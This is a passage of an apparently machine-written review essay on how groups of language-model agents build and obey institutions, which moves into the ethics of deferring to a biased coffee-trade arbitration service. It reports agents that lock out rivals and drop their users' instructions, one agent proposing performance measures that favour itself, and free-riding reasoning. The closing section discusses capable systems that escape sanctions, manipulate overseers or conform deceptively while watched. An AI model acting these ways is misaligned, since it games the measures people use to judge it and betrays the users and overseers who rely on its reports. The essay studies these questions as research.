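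Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, found the same kind of robustness in a simulated settlement. They gave its inhabitants false information and, in another test, replaced the programs that controlled them with a language model. The settlement's software still rejected invalid actions and never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete. But they did not test agents that were trying to bypass the software.

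### Agents that choose their institution

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents choose their institution, which the agents in the earlier experiments could not do. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens, join one of two groups, and decide how many tokens to put into their group's project. The experiment multiplies each group's total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.

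If all seven agents join the same group, each agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributes. Yet if everyone contributes all 20 tokens, each agent receives 32. In one of the groups, members can also spend a token to take 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1. The agents themselves decide whom to punish or reward.

| | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
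|---|---|---|---|
| People in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Models that reason before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less than the others. o1-mini's explanations often included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking may not hold today.

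The results don't show that the option to punish made agents cooperate, because agents already inclined to contribute may also be more likely to join a group with sanctions. Copies of o3-mini at its medium setting always joined that group but contributed only about half their tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested the effect of punishment more directly by adding it to a similar game. With punishment, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round, but language-model agents contributed slightly fewer at every model size tested.

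*CoopEval* (2026) lets agents design their own contracts or mediators and vote on which to use. A contract commits agents to share their gains with those who cooperate, while a mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that contracts and mediators led to much more cooperation than repeated play or reputation did. Contracts and mediators take effect automatically once agents accept them, so agents do not have to rely on one another to carry out punishments.

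### Fishing communities that write laws

Much of the research on self-government among language models builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. In 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario, the agents exhausted the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. GovSim's agents could discuss how much to take but could not pass binding laws.

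In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity, so the agents can catch 50 units per round indefinitely, and they need only 35 to survive. They can propose laws as short Python programs, which run automatically if a majority votes for them. A law can limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member.

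With eight models and five runs of each, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (*p* = 0.21). When the lake's capacity gradually fell to 56, it could no longer feed all five agents. Laws then made almost no difference, and the success rate was 0% without them and 2.5% with them.

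The agents often proposed laws that would expel some members to save the rest, but rarely voted for them. Rehm took one such law and varied only how the ballot presented it. The law received 8.3% of votes when a preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 54.7% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Many voters described the expulsion in their own words and still voted for the law.

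Once a law passed, software carried it out, so agents obeyed catch limits whether or not they expected others to. But the community still depended on its members to pass useful laws. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate under scarcity only to 15%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised the rate to 27.5%, as did letting the models reason for longer.

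Agents have also built an institution without being asked. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with conflicting instructions had to share software. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the study, describes how some agreed to hold a tournament and step down if they lost, even though stepping down meant abandoning their users' instructions. Apparently no program forced the losers to leave, so this is the closest case to authority based on acceptance alone. But acceptance depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 settled 98% of its conflicts through truces, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most likely to lock rivals out.

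### An institution without automatic penalties

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an institution's announcements. A researcher could do this in the Cournot market by keeping the Oracle and its notices but removing the fines and suspensions. The notices would have to state truthfully that nothing happens automatically to a firm that ignores them. Comparing this condition with the fixed written prohibition would show what regular public announcements add, and comparing it with the full institution would show the effect of the penalties.

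The first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, so researchers could look for a clue in the existing records of how firms behaved before then, when they had read about penalties but not paid any.

A registry that chooses a common message protocol would be a better setting for the new condition than the Cournot market, where both firms earn more if they ignore the institution together. With the registry, each agent has reason to comply if the others do. The researcher could program the other agents to follow or ignore the registry and let the tested agent see which they do. Each explanation for compliance then makes a different prediction.

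| Why the agent complies | No penalties, others follow | No penalties, others ignore | Penalties, others ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects others to comply | Complies | Doesn't comply | Doesn't comply |
| It avoids penalties | Doesn't comply | Doesn't comply | Complies |
| It follows official instructions | Complies | Complies | Complies |

To rule out copying, the registry should also switch to a new protocol, and the tested agent should choose first. Real agents may comply for several reasons at once. If so, the rates in the three conditions would indicate how much each reason matters.

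### Why institutions may not be enough

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical companion to the Cournot paper, argues that training cannot guarantee good behavior from capable agents. It proposes changing the agents' environment so that complying becomes each agent's best response. This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules that would lead self-interested players to a desired outcome.

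*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a recent theorem on the limits of mechanism design. When contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't specify what to do in every situation, no mechanism can completely close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and what would be best for the group. Prosocial agents, which give weight to the group's welfare as well as their own, can close it.

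For example, an exporter's agent might notice that a shipment of coffee is damp when no rule requires it to tell the buyer. Suppose a warning would lower the exporter's payoff by 1 and raise the buyer's by 5. A self-interested agent would stay silent, but one that values each unit of the buyer's payoff at more than a fifth of a unit of its own would give the warning. The registry could add a rule about damp coffee, but it can't foresee every problem of this kind.

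*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) explains another limit, from a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a deal is worth to them. In general, no voluntary, unsubsidized mechanism can both give them a reason to be honest and ensure that they make every worthwhile deal. Each side can gain by misstating what the deal is worth to it, so some worthwhile deals fail. Agents that were honest even when lying would benefit them could avoid this loss.

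Making agents prosocial is difficult too. In the research behind the theorem on incomplete contracts, agents were made prosocial by instructions to maximise group welfare. In the POLIS test with no cap on requests, a similar instruction reduced the efficiency of GPT-4.1 Mini groups from 0.997 to 0.825, because some agents requested enough for everyone's needs. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. Prompts can also reverse prosocial tendencies. When Rehm's agents voted on their own expulsion under severe scarcity, 91% accepted it after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest.

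Capable agents may also adapt to an institution's rules. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that incentives weaken as participants adjust to them, so institutions stop working unless they keep changing. In one tournament that Anthropic studied, an agent proposed performance measures that subtly favored it.

Automatic penalties also depend on the honesty of whoever controls them. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the enforcement software dishonestly. The software allowed 71 crimes by that organisation's agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against others. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

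The agents could have stopped reporting crimes to the dishonest software or proposed expelling an agent of the organisation that ran it, but they did neither. They kept taking complaints to an institution that never upheld them, whereas in Mailath and colleagues' model a court loses its authority when people see that it has misled them.

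## Should an AI agent defer to whatever institution others obey?

Experiments can show whether agents keep using a dishonest institution, but whether they should is a question for ethics and political philosophy.

Suppose three large importers set up an arbitration service for the coffee trade. It has clear rules, decides cases within an hour and handles disputes between outsiders fairly, but when a founder is a party, it resolves every doubt in the founder's favor. Most agents in the trade use the service and boycott firms that ignore its rulings. The service rules that a small exporter delivered late to a founder, although the records suggest that the founder changed the delivery date. The exporter refuses to pay, and an agent that buys from the exporter for a roaster must decide whether to join the boycott.

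The roaster may have a selfish reason to join, since other agents might shun a firm that doesn't. It would have the same reason if the ruling were fair, so this can't settle whether the agent ought to join.

### The case for deference

Gillian Hadfield, who built the boycott model with Weingast, argues for AI agents that can read and support the rules of the communities they work in. She makes the case with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the fact that nobody can write complete instructions. A retailer might tell its agent to choose suppliers on price, quality and reliability, but those criteria don't cover what to do when a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election.

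Communities disagree about such cases, and their answers change, so values fixed in training would leave gaps and go out of date. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) makes a similar objection to written constitutions for AI systems. A phrase such as "due process" is very general, and human societies rely on courts with their own procedures to decide what it requires.

Hadfield and her co-authors also argue that AI agents should not displace people's power to decide the norms, laws and values of their own communities, as would happen if a few developers settled those values for everyone. They propose instead a Model Specification Institution, in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for agents and answer the agents' questions about hard cases. Democratic procedures, not developers, would determine who sits on these bodies.

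Hadfield and her co-authors' other main argument is that AI agents should join in punishing violations of the law, for example by refusing to deal with a company that defies court orders. Firms obey many laws partly because their business partners would otherwise leave. If AI agents replaced those partners and traded with anyone, firms would have less reason to obey.

One formal account distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance. A competent agent earns, on average across the communities it might enter, nearly as much as an agent that already knows each community's rules and penalties. A compliant agent follows the rules even when nobody would punish a breach. Sanction regret measures compliance by counting the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those it would commit by following the community's equilibrium, with later acts given less weight. A competent agent might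 take an undetectable bribe from a supplier, which a compliant agent would refuse.

Current models are not very good at learning a community's rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in simulated communities, such as a café, with arbitrary hidden rules about matters like which door to use. A red X marked anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete tasks in new situations where the shortest route broke the rule. The best language model completed the tasks without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. Models sometimes changed their behavior after breaking the rule themselves, but they struggled to work it out by watching what other agents did and which ones received a red X.

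Agents may also mistake a habit for a rule. In an experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), members of a group shared their reasoning only with newcomers that followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Some members also had quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, even when this meant writing a sonnet before each answer and using up a limited word allowance. In a real trade, such agents could turn one importer's habit into something everyone seems to expect. Both experiments support Hadfield's view that agents need institutions that state their rules clearly.

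### Living with disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, reach a similar position through a different argument. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they describe a society as a group whose members may never agree on values but can live together because they have ways to manage conflict. Opposing parties in a legislature, for example, can debate and pass laws without settling their deeper differences.

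In their theory, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, whereas Lewis explained conventions by mutual expectations. A norm is behavior encouraged by a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. What is appropriate depends on the setting, so a comedy-writing assistant may make jokes that a customer-service assistant should not.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) explain norm-following without appealing to payoffs. They suggest that people act by completing familiar patterns, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If language-model agents work this way, they may follow a group's norms without the threat of punishment, but may follow bad norms as readily as good ones.

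In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics. They recommend giving AI systems more information about their context, letting communities customise them, updating them through continual feedback, and dividing control among many overlapping authorities. In the coffee trade, this could mean traders write their own rules while courts and regulators keep some power over the arbitrators.

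Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism, since researchers can still study which ways of managing conflict work, and societies can defend bans on extreme acts such as war crimes on the grounds that they protect coexistence. But they accept that appropriate behavior is not always good. They point out that people in slave-holding societies considered slavery appropriate, and that ideas of what is appropriate can suppress discussion that would reveal how unpopular a regime is.

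The exporter may pay an unfair award because it can't survive a boycott. The trade will then be peaceful, but peace alone doesn't show that an institution treats people acceptably.

### How punishment can support almost any rule

The main argument against deferring to whatever others obey comes from research on cultural evolution. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modeled groups whose members follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it and punish anyone who fails to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, this strategy can be stable whether or not the rule benefits the group.

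Suppose each of 20 firms must pay the founders an annual fee of 2. If a firm refuses, each of the other 19 imposes a penalty of 0.5 on it, at a cost of 0.1 to itself. Refusing would save a firm 2 but lose it 9.5, so each firm pays. Paying the fee but not punishing another firm's refusal would save 0.1 but could lose 9 in penalties from the remaining 18 firms, so each firm also punishes. These incentives are the same whether the fee funds a useful service or benefits only the founders.

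Henrich and Boyd (2001) found that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can stabilise costly punishment of this kind. This is a concern for language models because they often go along with a majority.

An agent that defers to an institution because others do also makes that institution harder for others to disobey. Suppose the exporter sells to 40 firms, loses 4 for each one that boycotts it, and would have to pay 100 under the unfair ruling. If 20 firms follow the service's rulings, a boycott costs the exporter 80, so refusing is cheaper than paying. If ten more firms adopt agents that defer simply because others do, a boycott costs 120 and paying becomes cheaper. If all ten agents run on the same model, one developer's training choice could have determined whether the exporter pays.

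Agents that only follow others also can't abandon a bad institution, because each will wait for the rest to leave. But if a million copies of a model stopped obeying a court at the same moment, they would give their developer great political power. Hadfield and her co-authors do not want agents to act as citizens with their own political views.

Sanction regret doesn't resolve this problem. Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to respond to fair punishment, but their measure counts every act the community classifies as punishable, fairly or not. If the coffee trade punishes firms for dealing with the exporter, an agent can avoid regret only by joining the boycott. Using the measure therefore requires a separate way to tell whether the institution deserves support.

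### What makes authority legitimate?

Legal philosophers have long tried to explain how an institution that people obey differs from one they ought to obey. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that every legal system rests on a rule of recognition, a practice in which officials use shared tests to decide what counts as law. British judges, for example, treat acts of Parliament as law. Officials must accept these tests as a common standard, while ordinary people need only obey most of the laws, for whatever reason.

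The arbitrators act as officials in the coffee trade. If they all treat the founders' charter as the source of valid rulings, and the traders mostly comply, the ruling against the exporter is valid within that system. Hart's account can help a newcomer identify which institution a group follows, but it doesn't show that the newcomer ought to obey. Hart thought a legal duty was morally binding only if there were sound moral reasons to comply (*Legal Obligation and Authority*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

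Hart also suggested, at least in his early work, that obligations in general arise from rules that a group practices and backs with serious pressure. Critics reply that people regularly urge mugging victims to hand over their wallets, yet the victims have no obligation to do so. Other traders may have much the same reason for urging the exporter to pay.

Under Joseph Raz's test of legitimacy, the normal justification thesis, someone has legitimate authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgement. MIT OpenCourseWare calls this a service conception because it treats helping people act on reasons that already bind them as the government's main function. A legitimate directive replaces a person's own assessment of those reasons, rather than being weighed alongside them.

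Raz was writing about people, so for a software agent the relevant reasons are presumably its owner's, including the owner's moral duties to others. Suppose the roaster's agent would judge 75% of disputes correctly, while the arbitration service is right in 90% of disputes between outsiders but only 55% of those involving a founder. If only accuracy matters, the agent should follow the service's rulings in disputes between outsiders and use its own judgment when a founder is involved.

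An agent that reconsidered every case would gain little from an arbitrator. Raz argued that an authority is useful only if people can identify its decisions without reopening the questions it was meant to settle. The agent can meet this requirement because it can check whether a founder is a party to the case without retrying it.

Himma argues in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that Raz's test fails as an account of moral legitimacy, because better judgement may not confer a right to rule. An expert taster, for instance, may know more about coffee than a roaster without having any right to choose the roaster's suppliers.

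Traders need disputes to end, as well as to be decided accurately. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), grounds authority in a community's need to coordinate for the common good. On this view, a body has at least presumptive authority if people need a common solution and will in fact follow its decisions. Suppose each side loses 10 when a dispute goes unresolved, while outsiders lose only 4 on average from the service's bias. Outsiders are then better off with the biased service than with none.

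This is the strongest philosophical support for following an institution because others do, but the philosopher Leslie Green objects that people can have good reason to match others without having a duty to obey anyone. The need for final decisions doesn't justify the bias either, since a neutral service could provide them equally well, and authority in coordination problems is often indeterminate. Finnis himself thought that unjust laws lack the usual moral authority, although people may sometimes have to comply to avoid undermining an otherwise just system.

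The roaster's past use of the service doesn't create an obligation if the service is clearly unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Rawls's view that even consent to clearly unjust institutions creates no obligation. An agent should also need a stronger reason to punish on an institution's behalf than to comply with it, because a firm that pays an unfair award bears the cost itself, while joining the boycott harms the exporter.

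### Limits on deference

An agent could limit its deference to institutions acting within their lawful powers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses law as a guide to how AI systems should behave. Many legal systems let courts set aside a biased arbitrator's award, so the roaster's agent could decline to act on the ruling until a court had considered it.

The best objection is that laws can be unjust too, as laws that upheld slavery were. A government may also have captured the courts that decide whether an institution has exceeded its powers. But a legal limit at least gives people a public standard for checking an agent's decision. Hadfield and her co-authors say that citizens' refusal to go along with decrees that exceed legal limits is an important defense against governments that erode democracy. Where there is little law, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*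 (Hadfield, 2026) recommends building ways to make and implement rules, including a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents. These replies make the legal limit more useful, but they don't make unjust laws acceptable.

Another approach is to set fixed moral limits that no institution can override. An agent could refuse to forge evidence or to join a boycott that cut off someone's medicine, whatever the arbitrators decided. Someone has to choose these limits, though, and if developers do, the problem of standing returns. Leibo and colleagues also argue that supposedly neutral principles carry the assumptions of a particular culture.

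The reply is to keep the limits few and let an agent use them only to refuse to act, not to impose a different outcome. Leibo and colleagues themselves would let a base model's provider keep fundamental safety guardrails while communities adapt the rest. This seems reasonable for grave harms, but it would do little about ordinary commercial bias like the arbitration service's.

A contestability requirement would address that bias more directly. The agent would follow the service only if the people affected could challenge its rulings before someone the founders don't control. But a right to complain can be worthless, as it was under the dishonest enforcement software in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. Some of the people affected may also be unable to bring a challenge, like the peasant whom an elite's rules could leave unprotected.

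An outside panel could test whether appeals are genuine by deciding a sample of cases again with the parties' names removed. If founders did much worse when the panel didn't know who they were, the agent would have good evidence of bias. For people who can't appeal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents could use computational models of contractualist reasoning, which judges rules by whether the people affected could accept them. This might alert an agent to the coffee pickers' interests, but it would not replace an appeal, because the agent may be wrong about what the pickers would accept and they would have no way to correct it.

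An agent can apply these limits together, and reaching one doesn't oblige it to campaign against the institution. The roaster's agent could follow rulings between outsiders, stay out of boycotts called on behalf of founders, and ask its owner to seek a review. That would protect the exporter from some of the pressure without giving the agent a political role. The roaster might then face a boycott itself, so the owner should know the risk and have a say in whether to take it.

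### Is norm-following the wrong target for very capable systems?

Some critics think that norm-following is the wrong goal for AI systems much more capable than people. People follow norms partly because others can sanction them for violations. A system that could ignore every sanction, or manipulate the people who impose them, would not have that reason to comply. Existing rules also depend on human limits. For example, a right to file objections with a registry works when each objection takes a person an hour, but an agent could file a million in that time without breaking any rule.

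Leibo and colleagues reply that the central danger is any person, AI system or coalition gaining overwhelming power. They recommend many centers of authority and decentralised monitoring and sanctioning of AI systems, designed to become stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. If this worked, no system could escape sanctions. But the plan aims to prevent any one system from becoming dominant, and it offers little protection if one does. It is also an open problem how to build monitoring and sanctions that become stronger under attack from a much more capable system.

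Hadfield and her colleagues could instead reply that a compliant agent would follow the rules even if nobody could punish it. But it is hard to train an agent to be compliant and to confirm that it will stay compliant when it becomes powerful. Good behavior under observation is weak evidence, since an agent that only wants to avoid punishment would behave the same way. Wynn and colleagues warn that making AI systems better at adopting social conventions could also make deceptive conformity easier. Training for this skill alone could therefore make it harder to tell whether a capable system is compliant.
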